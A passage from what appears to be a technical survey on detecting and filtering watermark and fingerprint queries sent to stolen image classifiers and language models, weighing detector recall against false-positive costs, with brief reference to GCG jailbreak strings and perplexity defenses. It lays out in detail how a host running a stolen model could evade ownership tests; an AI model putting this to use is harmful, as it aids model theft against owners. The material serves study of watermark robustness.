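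The last column compares filtering with not stealing the model. The host could have run the legal model for everybody and lost 15 points, so stealing is no longer worthwhile once filtering loses more than that. This comparison ignores the models' running costs and the legal risk. A host that refuses flagged queries reaches that point at an FPR of 17%, since 0.17 × 90 ≈ 15. A host that reroutes them to the legal model never quite reaches it, because wrongly flagged customers still get the service they would have had without the theft.

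I think this weakens the central argument more than its supporters acknowledge. At an AUC of 0.95, a host facing a one-match rule has to flag about 56% of genuine queries. If it refuses them, it loses about half of all its correct answers and would do better to run the legal model. If it reroutes them, it loses a little over 8 of the points it gained by stealing and keeps the other 6 or 7.

In a tampering test, rerouting gives wrongly flagged customers exactly the service the owner intended, which may be better than what other customers get. Hoque and colleagues call an average false positive rate of 3.3% a cost that the provider "can easily pay".

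The harm can be smaller than these figures suggest if flagged questions are unusually hard. If the stolen model would have answered only half of them correctly, refusing them lowers accuracy on those questions by 50 points instead of 90. The harm can also be larger when the host returns random labels, because accuracy counts a wrong answer as no worse than a refusal, but a customer may act on a wrong answer instead of asking someone else.

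A host can also alter every answer instead of using a detector. This amounts to an FPR of 100%, but the host hopes that each alteration does very little harm. Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase every answer, and two of the ten fingerprint questions still matched, the minimum their rule requires. They add that paraphrasing everything is expensive and can make the answers worse.

### When a refusal gives the host away

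Another drawback of refusing is that the owner can count refusals. If a service refuses 1% of ordinary requests, the chance that it refuses four or more of eight ordinary-looking prompts from the owner is less than one in a million. The owner can strengthen the comparison by also sending non-fingerprint prompts on the same subjects and checking that the service answers them.

This gives the owner a reason to investigate by other means, such as sending new kinds of query or asking a court for access to the weights, but it doesn't prove ownership, since the owner still has no matches. The comparison is much weaker for gibberish prompts, because an honest service might refuse those too.

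### A day's traffic

Suppose a host receives one million queries in a day, 1,000 of them fingerprint queries, and its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 950 fingerprint queries and 9,990 genuine queries from ordinary customers, so its precision is 950/10,940, or 8.7%.

Based on the table's figures, refusing those genuine queries would lose about 9,000 correct answers a day, and rerouting them to the legal model would lose about 1,500. If only ten of the million queries were fingerprint queries, precision would fall to about 0.1%, but these losses would hardly change.

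The detector misses 50 of the 1,000 fingerprint queries. If one owner sent all 1,000 and needed only a handful of matches, those 50 would be enough to expose the host, even though the detector caught 95% of the queries. If the owner's rule required half of the 1,000 to match, the host would easily escape identification and could raise its detection threshold to wrongly flag fewer customers.

### Averages and the customers behind them

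Even at a 1% false positive rate, a customer who sends 100 queries has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer, if false positives are independent. A program that makes a long chain of queries, each depending on the last, could fail most of the time.

In practice, false positives are more likely to fall on the customers whose inputs are unusual. Suppose 2% of the traffic comes from people writing in a language that the detector's training data barely covered, and all the false positives fall on them. The overall FPR is still 1%, but half of their queries get a worse answer. Those customers will leave, and the host loses 2% of its business instead of annoying everyone slightly. To see this coming, the host has to calculate the loss separately for each group:

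loss = Σ (group's share of traffic) × (group's FPR) × (group's harm per flagged query).

Ordinary safety filters provide some evidence that flags cluster like this. *AdaptPrint* (2026) tailors fingerprint questions to each service and tests how well they pass such filters. Most of the flags came from medical and fitness services rather than from explicitly harmful content. Those filters look for different things from a fingerprint detector, so the result is only suggestive. A host might also cause such clustering deliberately. Nasery, Contente and colleagues point out that if a host learned that an owner tests with medical questions, it could block the whole subject. Its medical customers would then lose the service altogether.

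The harm per query also varies between groups. Nasery, Contente and colleagues measure quality by average accuracy on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia. One of their methods blocks words that recur across several drafts of an answer. When they applied it to every query, it did the most damage on factual questions, because the blocked word is often the fact itself. A customer who uses the service to look things up would notice this long before the average fell much.

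## Trigger images in classifiers: from easy detection to a measured loss of accuracy

Papers on image classifiers call fingerprint queries triggers or key images. The abstract images that Adi and colleagues trained into their classifiers look nothing like the photographs most customers send. To catch them, a host has to distinguish the two kinds of picture. This is a routine task for a neural network, and the stolen classifier is already well suited to it.

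Hitaj and Mancini built a detector from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed the last layer so that each classifier produced a list of features for an image instead of a label. They then trained a small three-layer network to use those features to tell clean images from possible triggers. Half of the examples were clean images and half were abstract ones, some collected online and some generated by a script. Each pass through the training data took less than two seconds on an ordinary laptop. The detector's accuracy ranged from 93.0% to 95.8% across five classifiers standing in for the stolen model. The host gives each flagged image a random label.

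Hitaj and Mancini conclude that fewer than 10% of triggers would get past the detector and that the service would keep its quality. Neither conclusion follows from the accuracy alone, and they don't report a separate false-positive rate (FPR). On a balanced test set, the FPR and the share of triggers missed add up to twice the error rate. That sum is 8.4% for the best detector and 14.1% for the worst, so the best detector's FPR and miss rate could each be anywhere from 0% to 8.4%. If the errors split evenly, between 4% and 7% of genuine images would get a random label out of 1,000, which would nearly always be wrong.

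The host also has to guess what the triggers look like. Hitaj and Mancini's detector borrows from earlier work on telling computer-generated images from photographs, and it may have learned much the same distinction. If so, it would flag customers who send diagrams or screenshots and miss an owner whose triggers are ordinary photographs. They added doctored photographs to the training set to cover more cases, but they give no results for any kind of trigger absent from it.

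### A host that knows the scheme

Li and colleagues tested a host that has 10% of the original training images, makes an equal number of triggers using the owner's published method, and trains a detector on both. They tested it on several earlier schemes, whose triggers included abstract images and photographs with visible text or noise added. A small three-layer network reached an AUC above 0.94, and a detector built on the early layers of a larger classifier, ResNet-18, reached 0.98. If the scores for triggers and genuine images were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 would still flag about 10% of genuine images when set to catch 95% of triggers.

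Li and colleagues designed their own triggers to defeat such detectors. A small network, the encoder, takes an ordinary image and the owner's logo and produces a near-copy of the image. A second network is trained to tell the copies from the originals, while the encoder is trained to make copies that the second network misclassifies. The owner then trains the classifier to give each copy a secret, randomly chosen label. Against these triggers, the same two detectors reached AUCs of only about 0.5 and 0.65. If the detector's scores were normally distributed, a host with an AUC of 0.65 would have to flag 86% of genuine images to catch 95% of the triggers.

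The triggers may be easier to detect than they seem. The copies must differ from the originals in some way, or a classifier couldn't label them differently. The trained classifiers gave the secret label to more than 90% of the copies, and their accuracy on ordinary images hardly fell, so the stolen model must distinguish most copies from originals. The host has that model, and a detector that scores only 0.65 using the model's features is probably a poor one.

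### One detector against eleven schemes

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) trained 55 classifiers, one for each combination of 11 published watermarking schemes and five datasets, and tried to detect each classifier's triggers.

Lee and colleagues' detector is trained without any triggers. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds images well only if they resemble its training data. They trained one for each class, using half of the dataset's test images. When a query arrives, the host gets a label from the stolen model, rebuilds the image with the autoencoder for that label, and measures the difference between the two versions in three ways. The host flags the image if any measure exceeds its threshold. They set the thresholds so that the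 detector would flag at most 0.1% of the images used to train the autoencoders.

The table gives the detector's accuracy, in per cent, for six of the schemes. Each test used equal numbers of triggers and genuine images, so guessing would score 50%.

| Trigger | MNIST (digits) | GTSRB (traffic signs) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes of photo) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
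| Ordinary image with added noise | 98.4 | 97.8 | 99.6 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| Abstract image | 99.5 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 81.0 | 60.0 |
| Image from an unrelated dataset | 98.3 | 97.9 | 49.7 | 86.7 | 39.4 |
| Near-copy made from an image and a logo (Li and colleagues) | 94.8 | 85.6 | 89.4 | 87.1 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 62.5 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 55.5 |
| Entangled trigger (Jia and colleagues) | 98.6 | 92.2 | 52.5 | 87.8 | 84.5 |

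Lee and colleagues count a classifier as vulnerable if detection accuracy is at least 85%, which it was for 38 of the 55 classifiers. They say that high accuracy lets the host evade the test without losing quality. That holds only if the false positive rate is low, which 85% accuracy doesn't guarantee. It could mean 70% recall with no false positives, or 100% recall with a false positive rate of 30%.

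Some of the results do limit what the FPR could be. On CIFAR-10, the detector was 100% accurate against two schemes that the table leaves out, so it flagged no genuine images in those trials. On TinyImageNet, it was only 39.4% accurate against images from an unrelated dataset. This is worse than guessing, so it must have flagged more genuine images than triggers, and its FPR must have been at least 21%, over two hundred times the 0.1% target. Each TinyImageNet autoencoder had only about 25 training images, and thresholds fitted to so few didn't work on new images.

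The near-copies were much easier to detect here than in the trials by Li and colleagues. If the FPR on CIFAR-10 was close to zero, as the perfect scores suggest, an accuracy of 89.4% means the detector caught about 79% of them. A detector that does this well at one threshold would normally have an AUC of at least 0.89, compared with the 0.65 that Li and colleagues measured. Lee and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a naive attack. Catching 79% would easily be enough to prevent a claim, because the owner in that scheme claims a model only if nearly all the triggers match.

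Ordinary images with wrong labels held up best against the detector, and Lee and colleagues recommend choosing triggers from the same distribution as the training data. A detector that looked only at the images couldn't do better than chance on these triggers, but this one did, probably because it also uses the model's answer. If the stolen model labels a dog as a truck, the host runs the dog image through an autoencoder trained only on trucks, which reconstructs it poorly.

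### How entangled watermarks work

Jia and colleagues tied their triggers to ordinary data for a different reason. They were worried about model extraction, in which a thief queries the owner's service many times and trains a copy on the answers. The thief's queries are ordinary images, so the copy never learns how the original responds to triggers.

To see why, they trained a small network on handwritten digits, using digits with a white square in the corner as triggers. The triggers activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones. The network had in effect learned two separate tasks. This separation probably also explains why a stolen model's features are so useful for detecting triggers.

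Entangled watermarks push the two tasks onto the same neurons. The owner proceeds in three steps.

1. **Make the triggers.** The owner chooses a source class and a target class, such as two kinds of clothing, and stamps a small pattern on images from the source class. The source images can also come from another dataset. A gradient calculation picks the position for the stamp. The owner may then adjust the pixels slightly, partly so that an unmarked model won't mistake the trigger for the target class.
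2. **Change the training objective.** Ordinary training minimises the classification error. The owner subtracts from that error a term that measures how thoroughly triggers and target-class images mix inside the network.
3. **Alternate the training data.** The network trains on several batches of ordinary images with the extra term switched off, then on one batch of triggers and target-class images with it switched on.

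The extra term is the soft nearest neighbour loss. Let *x*ᵢ be the network's internal representation of image *i*, and let the two groups be triggers and target-class images. For *N* images the loss is

SNNL = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ Σ exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖²/*T*) over *j* ≠ *i* in the same group ÷ Σ exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ‖²/*T*) over all *k* ≠ *i* ].

The fraction measures how much of an image's closeness to other images comes from its own group. If the groups form separate clusters, the fraction is near 1 and the loss is near 0. If two groups of equal size mix completely, the fraction is about one half and the loss is about log 2, or 0.69. The temperature *T* controls how much distant images count. The full objective is

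classification error − κ × (SNNL summed over the network's layers),

so a larger κ mixes the groups more, at some cost in accuracy.

Jia and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. A copy made by extraction gave the expected label for 58% of entangled triggers, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Across all their tests, entanglement lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by an average of 0.81 percentage points.

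### The price of filtering them

Jia and colleagues then considered a host that runs an extracted model and suspects a watermark but doesn't know the trigger. They gave it two standard anomaly detectors, which look for unusual data without examples of what to find. Local Outlier Factor flags a point when the space around it is unusually empty compared with the space around its neighbours. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that only a few splits separate from the rest. Both detectors used the activations of the last hidden layer, which worked better than using the images themselves. The host gave flagged images a random label.

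| Detector | Triggers caught | Accuracy lost on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Local Outlier Factor | 99.93% | 7.0 points |
| Isolation Forest | 92.82% | 8.64 points |

This is the clearest measurement of how filtering affects a stolen classifier's accuracy. Jia and colleagues don't report the FPR, but it can be estimated from the formula for accuracy loss. The extracted model is right about 90% of the time and a random label 10%, so flagging an image lowers the chance of a correct answer by about 80 points. A loss of 7.0 points then implies an FPR of about 9%, and a loss of 8.64 points implies about 11%. The true rates are probably higher, because unusual images tend to be hard to classify. If the model would have classified only half of the flagged images correctly, the FPRs would be about 18% and 22%.

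These figures also show that the entanglement was far from complete. If a detector catches 99.93% of triggers at an FPR of 9%, the total variation distance between trigger and genuine queries is at least 0.91, and at an FPR of 18% it would still be at least 0.82. Most genuine images are still easy to tell from triggers, and the accuracy loss comes from the minority that aren't.

### Would a thief accept the loss?

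Filtering with Local Outlier Factor lowers the extracted model's accuracy from about 90% to about 83%. The thief already has the training images but not their labels. If paying people to label some of those images would produce a model with 83% accuracy, stealing the model and filtering its queries wouldn't be worthwhile.

Rerouting flagged images to the thief's own legal model would reduce accuracy much less than returning random labels. If that model were right 80% of the time, the loss would fall from 7 points to about 0.9.

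The host can also raise its threshold. Only 58% of the triggers work on the extracted model, so the host doesn't need to catch 99.93% of them. As described earlier, the owner can make its case with 30 queries if the match rate is above 23%. A host that returns random labels can bring the match rate below that by catching about 73% of the triggers. If it catches 95%, the match rate falls to about 12%, and the owner would need roughly 500 queries to show that the matches aren't just luck.

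If scores were normally distributed with equal spread for triggers and genuine images, raising the threshold until recall fell from 99.93% to 95% would cut the FPR from 9% to 0.2%. The accuracy loss would then be under 0.2 points, even with random labels. Real scores may not follow this pattern, because a few very odd genuine images could score higher than most triggers, and the FPR would then fall much more slowly. Jia and colleagues report one operating point for each detector and no ROC curve, so the seven-point loss is best read as the result of a threshold low enough to catch nearly every trigger.

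A more basic problem is that the triggers don't always work, even on the owner's own model. Lee and colleagues trained classifiers with the original code and got the expected label for 100% of triggers on MNIST, but for only 62.8% on CIFAR-100 and 15.5% on CIFAR-10. They consider the low figures insufficient to support an ownership claim. Jia and colleagues had themselves reported 25.7% on CIFAR-10, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, got 19.4%. A model that had never seen the triggers might match up to 10% by chance. At 15.5%, the owner would need more than a hundred queries to prove ownership, even against a host with no filter.

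The autoencoder detector's results on two datasets add to the doubt that the harm from false positives does much to protect the owner. On MNIST, where the triggers work every time, its accuracy of 98.6% means it caught at least 97% of them at an FPR of no more than 3%. On CIFAR-10 it did little better than guessing, but the triggers mostly fail there anyway.

### Triggers made from pieces of ordinary images

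Later schemes build the trigger out of ordinary data. *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combines images from two classes. One version pastes part of a car picture over the right half of an aeroplane picture and trains the model to call the result a bird. Other versions blend the two images or cut them into alternating stripes. The training objective also keeps the model's output for the trigger close to its outputs for cars and aeroplanes. A thief who extracts the model has to query it with cars and aeroplanes, so the stolen copy learns the watermark too.

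A model like this might label every mixture of a car and an aeroplane as a bird, which would make the watermark easy to imitate. Lv and colleagues therefore also train it on images combined in other ways, labelled as one of their two real classes. This step reduced the share of such mixtures that received the secret label from 52% to 5%.

They tested detection with Local Outlier Factor on CIFAR-10, for two models trained in different ways.

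| Model | Triggers caught | Genuine images flagged | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled images | 1.00% | 0.75% | 2.00 points |
| Trained first on unlabelled images | 4.88% | 0.50% | 2.63 points |

On average, the detector caught 2.94% of triggers and the host lost 2.32 points of accuracy. Flagging 0.75% of genuine images and giving them bad answers can lower accuracy by at most 0.75 points, so something else must account for the rest of the loss.

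The gap between 2.94% and 99.93% seems to overstate the advance on entangled watermarks, because the two trials used very different thresholds. This one flagged less than 1% of genuine images, while the earlier one flagged about 9% or more. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, raising the false positive rate here to 9% would lift recall to about 11% for the first model and 34% for the second. These triggers therefore still seem much harder for Local Outlier Factor to catch than entangled watermarks.

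Recall of 34% would not be enough to prevent an ownership claim. Lv and colleagues claim ownership if more than 30% of triggers match, and all of them match on an unmodified stolen model. If there are ten classes and the host returns random labels for flagged images, catching a share *r* of the triggers lowers the match rate to 1 − 0.9*r*. The host would have to catch 78% of the triggers to bring that rate below 30%.

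Yang and colleagues extend the idea to four classes. They shrink four images to a quarter of their size and tile them into one picture, which keeps more of each image than cutting and pasting does. To choose the classes, they group all the classes into four clusters by their features and take the class nearest the centre of each. The secret label is the class to which an unmarked model assigns the lowest probability.

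Yang and colleagues also discard unreliable triggers, keeping only those that work on the owner's model and on a trial copy but fail on an unmarked model. From these, they choose the triggers that the trial copy gives the secret label most confidently. On all three datasets in their main comparison, every remaining trigger worked on the owner's model and none worked on an unmarked one. This lets them claim ownership at a match rate of 20%. A host with ten classes that returns random labels would have to catch 89% of the triggers to keep the match rate below that threshold, compared with 78% under the rule of Lv and colleagues. More reliable triggers therefore raise the recall the host needs, even if they are no harder to detect. Neither round of selection checks whether a detector would flag the image, though such a check would be easy to add.

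### Are anomaly detectors a fair test?

Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest work without knowledge of the owner's scheme, so a detector built for that scheme might catch triggers that they miss.

The autoencoder detector, which had seen no triggers, was only 67.5% accurate against abstract images on CIFAR-10, perhaps because simple shapes are easy to reconstruct. Detectors trained on examples of abstract images did far better, with accuracies above 90% for Hitaj and Mancini and AUCs above 0.94 for Li and colleagues. Testing with only the autoencoder would have made abstract images seem a fairly safe choice of trigger.

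The composite triggers look vulnerable for the same reason. A picture that is half car and half aeroplane has a seam down the middle, and four tiled pictures have two seams that cross. The host can make as many examples as it likes from its own images and train a detector on them. Lv and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to try every method of combining images, every setting and every pair of classes. That may be true for reconstructing the secret trigger, but a detector only has to recognise that a picture is a composite. The false positives would fall mainly on customers who send collages or split-screen images, and many services could probably accept inconveniencing them.

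The published tests don't include this attack. Lv and colleagues tested detection only with Local Outlier Factor, and the paper's reviewers noted that it offers no guarantee against future adaptive attacks. Yang and colleagues tried four adaptive attacks, but in all four the attacker either trains the stolen model further or tries to guess the source classes. In the strongest, the attacker knows the tiling pattern and the four classes and retrains the model with them, which lowers the match rate to 27%, still above the 20% threshold. An attacker with that knowledge would surely do better to leave the model unchanged and block every tiled picture.

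Entangled watermarks are harder to detect because the stamp can be small and its shape is secret. Jia and colleagues compare the trigger to a cryptographic key, and concede that a host who knew the trigger could refuse every image containing it. A host who knows only the method could stamp many different patterns on images of every class and train one detector on them. Hoque and colleagues trained detectors on published methods in this way for tampering tests. Such a detector could learn to ignore merely unusual clothing and avoid many of the false positives that lowered the host's accuracy by seven points. But it might miss a stamp unlike any in its training set, and the owner can choose an unusual one.

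## Unnatural prompts in language models: filtering by perplexity

An owner can slightly change every pixel of a picture without visibly altering it, but replacing even one word of a text changes what a reader sees. When an owner searches for a prompt that makes a language model give a peculiar answer, the prompt therefore tends to look very strange.

Many of these searches use a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000. GCG starts from a string of random or placeholder tokens. At each step, it estimates which replacements would make the owner's chosen answer more likely, tries some of them and keeps the best. Because GCG chooses replacements only for their effect on the answer, and very few tokens would read naturally in any given position, the string is almost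 always gibberish after several hundred steps. One example query from Nasery, Contente and colleagues runs together fragments of Russian, French, Chinese and English, with a percent sign in the middle.

They tested a filter against three fingerprinting methods that rely on GCG:

- ProFLingo puts an optimised string of 32 tokens in front of an ordinary question, so that the model gives a wrong answer, such as that the sun rises in the north.
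- RoFL starts from random tokens and takes whatever the model replies as the target. It then optimises the string until the model and some of its descendants all give that reply.
- MergePrint looks for a query whose answer should survive if someone merges the model with another one, and then trains the model to give that answer.

### Log-perplexity and the host's threshold

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The host runs each query through a small model, which gives the probability of every token *x*ᵢ given the tokens before it. For a query of *n* tokens,

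log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

and perplexity is the exponential of that. A perplexity of 100 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had chosen each token at random from 100 equally likely ones.

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms add up to −7.60, so the log-perplexity is 7.60/4 = 1.90 and the perplexity is 6.7. Four unrelated tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each would give a log-perplexity of 9.21 and a perplexity of 10,000.

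The host can then set its threshold from the scores of genuine queries and refuse any query that scores above it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues took their genuine queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

Against purely random prompts, no other score would work better. If the owner drew each token at random from a vocabulary of size *V*, any given string of *n* tokens would have probability 1/*V*ⁿ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which the best possible detector uses, would then be

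*n* × (log-perplexity − log *V*).

Among prompts of the same length, ranking by this ratio gives the same order as ranking by log-perplexity, assuming that the small model describes genuine queries accurately and that the fingerprint queries are random. GCG's output is close enough to random for the score to work very well, but an owner who writes queries some other way may leave traces that perplexity doesn't measure.

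### Nearly every optimised fingerprint caught

The perplexities of 128 RoFL fingerprints, scored with Meta's small model Llama-3.2-1B, hardly overlapped with those of WildChat queries, so the ROC curve was almost perfect. Nasery, Contente and colleagues achieved evasion rates at or near 100% against all three methods, with little or no loss on their benchmarks.

The much older GPT-2 also worked for ProFLingo, for MergePrint, and for RoFL fingerprints of a small Llama model. Against RoFL fingerprints of the larger Qwen-2.5-7B, it achieved an evasion rate of about 90%, compared with 100% for Llama-3.2-1B. Whether that difference matters depends on how many matches the owner requires. If detections are independent, a host that detects 90% of fingerprint queries passes an eight-query test 43% of the time when one match is enough to expose it, and more than 99% of the time when the owner needs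 four.

A later experiment in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) had a similar result. A filter set to flag 1% of 735 real user prompts caught every random-token prompt but missed a third of the prompts that a language model had written.

A filter therefore seems able to catch most gibberish queries with few false positives. But the benchmarks behind the "little or no loss" finding consist of well-formed questions, and customers send many other kinds of prompts.

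### Genuine text that scores high

WildChat is a fairer test than the benchmarks because its queries come from real users. But the ROC curve pools all of these queries, so it could look almost perfect even if the filter refused a large share of some small group of queries.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, measured the false positives of a perplexity filter meant to stop people from using GCG strings to get past a model's safety training. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests written in plain English. The filter caught nearly all of the GCG strings, but it also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval set, averaged over five scoring models. The rate ranged from 2.7% with the best model to 11.1% with the worst.

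The threshold was chosen so that the filter would flag none of the plain English requests, but it still flagged about one in sixteen ordinary instructions. A threshold that suits one collection of prompts can be much too low for another. Because GCG strings have such high perplexity, a host could probably have raised this threshold and kept most of the filter's recall.

Very short prompts are a particular problem because one unlikely token can dominate the average. In the four-token example above, lowering the third token's probability from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the perplexity from 6.7 to 32. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the same change would raise the perplexity by only 17%. In a real example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, and misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it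 to 1,045.

Code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to have high perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, warns that they could cause many false positives. A pasted error log would probably score high too, since it is full of file paths and identifiers that a language model can't predict. The evidence is limited, because the report's warning isn't a measured rate. A host that serves programmers would have to run the filter on its own logs to measure its false positive rate.

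The choice of scoring model matters a lot for languages other than English. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, note that GPT-2's tokeniser splits a three-character Chinese greeting into six tokens. GPT-2 then predicts fragments of characters, which may be easier or harder than predicting whole words, so a threshold set on English chats doesn't carry over to such text. They also found that perplexity alone didn't cleanly separate ordinary English prompts from the same prompts in simple codes such as Base64, which appears in many files and logs.

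### Comparing fingerprinting methods

Several newer fingerprints avoid gibberish. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on more than 300 short texts about two invented families. To test a suspect service, the owner sends the first half of a text and checks how closely the reply matches the second half. The paper compares the perplexity of these texts with that of three older kinds of fingerprint query. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) reports almost identical figures for the older queries and adds two collections of ordinary instructions, Alpaca and Dolly. The table combines the averages from both papers with the two film reviews.

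| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Perplexity under LLaMA3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | 5,296 | 11,249 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 245 | 1,048 |
| Chain & Hash | 168 | 86 |
| KinGuard | 33 | 15 |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 124 | 48 |
| Ordinary instructions (Dolly) | 173 | 166 |
| "This film is good" | 137 | – |
| "This film is goodd" | 1,045 | – |

ProFLingo prompts stand out under either scorer. With GPT-2, a host could set its perplexity threshold at 2,000, which would let the misspelt review through and probably still catch most ProFLingo prompts. The gap is wider under LLaMA3, the better scorer, where ProFLingo's average perplexity is 236 times Alpaca's, compared with 43 times under GPT-2.

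The choice of scoring model matters even more for Instructional Fingerprinting, whose prompts are the jumbles of Chinese, Japanese and random words described earlier. Their average perplexity is six times that of Dolly's instructions under LLaMA3, but only 1.4 times under GPT-2, where it is also far lower than the misspelt review's. Chain & Hash, the method of Russinovich and colleagues, uses natural questions, which score slightly below Dolly's instructions under GPT-2 and well below them under LLaMA3. A perplexity filter that caught most Chain & Hash queries would also block a large share of ordinary instructions.

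These are averages, but a filter acts on individual prompts. An average of 168 could come from ten prompts that all score about 168, or from nine that score 20 and one that scores 1,500. A threshold of 1,000 would catch one prompt in the second group and none in the first. Neither study gives an ROC curve for a filter on these queries, so a host can't work out from the table what recall it would get at a given false-positive rate.

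Instead of refusing a high-perplexity prompt, a host could randomly delete a few of its characters and then answer it with the stolen model. When Xu, Tian and colleagues randomly deleted 5% of the characters in ProFLingo's prompts, the share that still worked fell from 100% to 26%. Deleting 10% reduced it to 12%. Someone who asked a badly spelt question would probably still get a useful answer, but someone who pasted in code might not.

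### Optimised prompts that pass the filter

A perplexity filter can't catch every prompt that GCG produces. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used GCG to make 300 prompts for each model. Each prompt combines the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" with an optimised string of 20 tokens that makes the model slightly prefer one of two related words, such as "cat" over "dog". The owner records which word a suspect model favours in each pair and compares these preferences with the original model's.

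A filter that used GPT-2 to score perplexity, with its threshold at the 99.9th percentile of 1,000 exam questions, let through 80.7% of the fingerprint prompts. Using only those prompts and the service's answers, the owner's test identified 92.2% of the further-trained descendants of Llama-3-8B, compared with 94.4% without the filter.

The prompts' design partly explains the difference from the earlier results. The owner asks only for a mild preference between two words, so the search may not have to depart as far from natural text as it does when forcing a whole reply. The plain instruction also lowers the prompt's log-perplexity, which is an average over its tokens. If the 20 optimised tokens had a log-perplexity of 8 and the instruction added eight tokens with a log-perplexity of 4, the whole prompt would have a log-perplexity of 6.9. That is a perplexity of about 950, compared with about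 3,000 for the optimised string alone.

The threshold was also very high. Only one or two of the 1,000 exam questions scored above it, and the filter caught 19.3% of the fingerprint prompts. If log-perplexities were normally distributed with equal spread, a host that accepted a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 46% of the prompts. To catch 95%, it would have to flag about 28% of genuine queries. So even for GCG prompts, a host that relies on GPT-2 and a single average may have to flag many genuine queries to catch most fingerprints.

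A windowed filter is harder to evade by padding odd text with ordinary text. It scores short stretches of a prompt separately and flags the prompt if any stretch scores too high. With stretches of ten tokens, Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged 8.9% of AlpacaEval's instructions on average, compared with 6.3% for the simple filter, because a genuine prompt can also contain an odd stretch.

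A host that knew Hu and colleagues' method would hardly need perplexity. All 300 prompts begin with the same instruction, which few customers would ever type. The owner sends each prompt 100 times, for a total of 30,000 queries, to estimate which word the model outputs most often. The host could look for the instruction or for prompts that keep recurring, and flag almost no genuine queries. The owner could vary the instruction, but would then have to optimise new strings for each version.

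Search methods have also improved. Jain and colleagues added a penalty for high perplexity to GCG's objective, and found that the modified search could not produce prompts that were both readable and effective. *AutoDAN* (2023) describes a later search whose strings had a perplexity of 12, well below the median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. An owner might be able to use such a method to find intrinsic fingerprints that don't look like gibberish.

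### Code-mixed triggers

Mixing languages is another way to keep perplexity low. The method in *Construction-Driven Injection* starts with a sentence in a language such as Bengali, Polish or Thai. It replaces some noun phrases with words from other less common languages and borrows some of a second language's grammar. The owner then edits the model's weights so this sentence produces a chosen reply. Customers are unlikely to type such a sentence by accident, but every word in it is real, so a multilingual model can predict it fairly well.

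These triggers have an average perplexity of 96, close to the 89 of Alpaca's instructions. Earlier code-mixed triggers average 104, triggers in ordinary language 153, and garbled ones 1,302. These figures were computed with the model before editing, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above. A perplexity threshold low enough to catch these triggers would also flag many ordinary instructions.

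Language identifiers, small programs that guess which language a text is in and need little compute, detect code-mixed triggers better than perplexity filters do. On average, two of these identifiers flagged 37% of the triggers and 3% of natural questions in the same languages. A filter's recall minus its false-positive rate can't exceed the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, so the distance between these triggers and natural questions must be at least 0.34, even though the triggers' average perplexity is close to normal.

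When the owner put the trigger inside a longer question, mostly in one language, the identifiers flagged only 4%. This may not help against a host that knows the method, because the host could train a classifier to spot a few foreign words in an otherwise ordinary sentence. *Construction-Driven Injection* tests only general-purpose filters.

A host may be able to detect the triggers because their perplexities fall in a narrow range. The average is 96 and none exceeds 102, so at least half must be between 90 and 102. Genuine prompts vary far more. If their log-perplexities were normally distributed around Alpaca's average with a standard deviation of 1, only about 5% would fall in that range. A host could flag prompts in the range instead of everything above a threshold, though it would do better to use this as one signal among several.

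The same applies to KinGuard's texts, whose perplexity of 15 under LLaMA3 is much lower than that of ordinary instructions. A filter that flagged every low score would also flag customers who paste in news articles, since the news texts that Xu, Han and Xing use as fingerprints average between 22 and 38 under the same scorer. But the host also has the stolen model, which was trained on KinGuard's texts for 300 epochs (passes through the data). The host could score each query with both the stolen model and an unrelated public one, and flag the query if the stolen model predicts it far better. A news article that neither model had memorised would get similar scores from both, so this comparison could avoid flagging many of the customers that a low-perplexity filter would flag.

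## Prompts that read like ordinary requests, and fingerprints spread over a whole topic

A filter for strange wording won't catch a fingerprint query that reads like an ordinary question. For example, the owner might train its model to answer "Deutsch" when asked "What is the official language of Germany?", while most models answer "German". A host that reads this question in its logs has no reason to treat it differently from a customer's question, so it has to go by something else, such as the subject of the query or a record of earlier tests.

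### Choosing an answer that is sensible but unlikely

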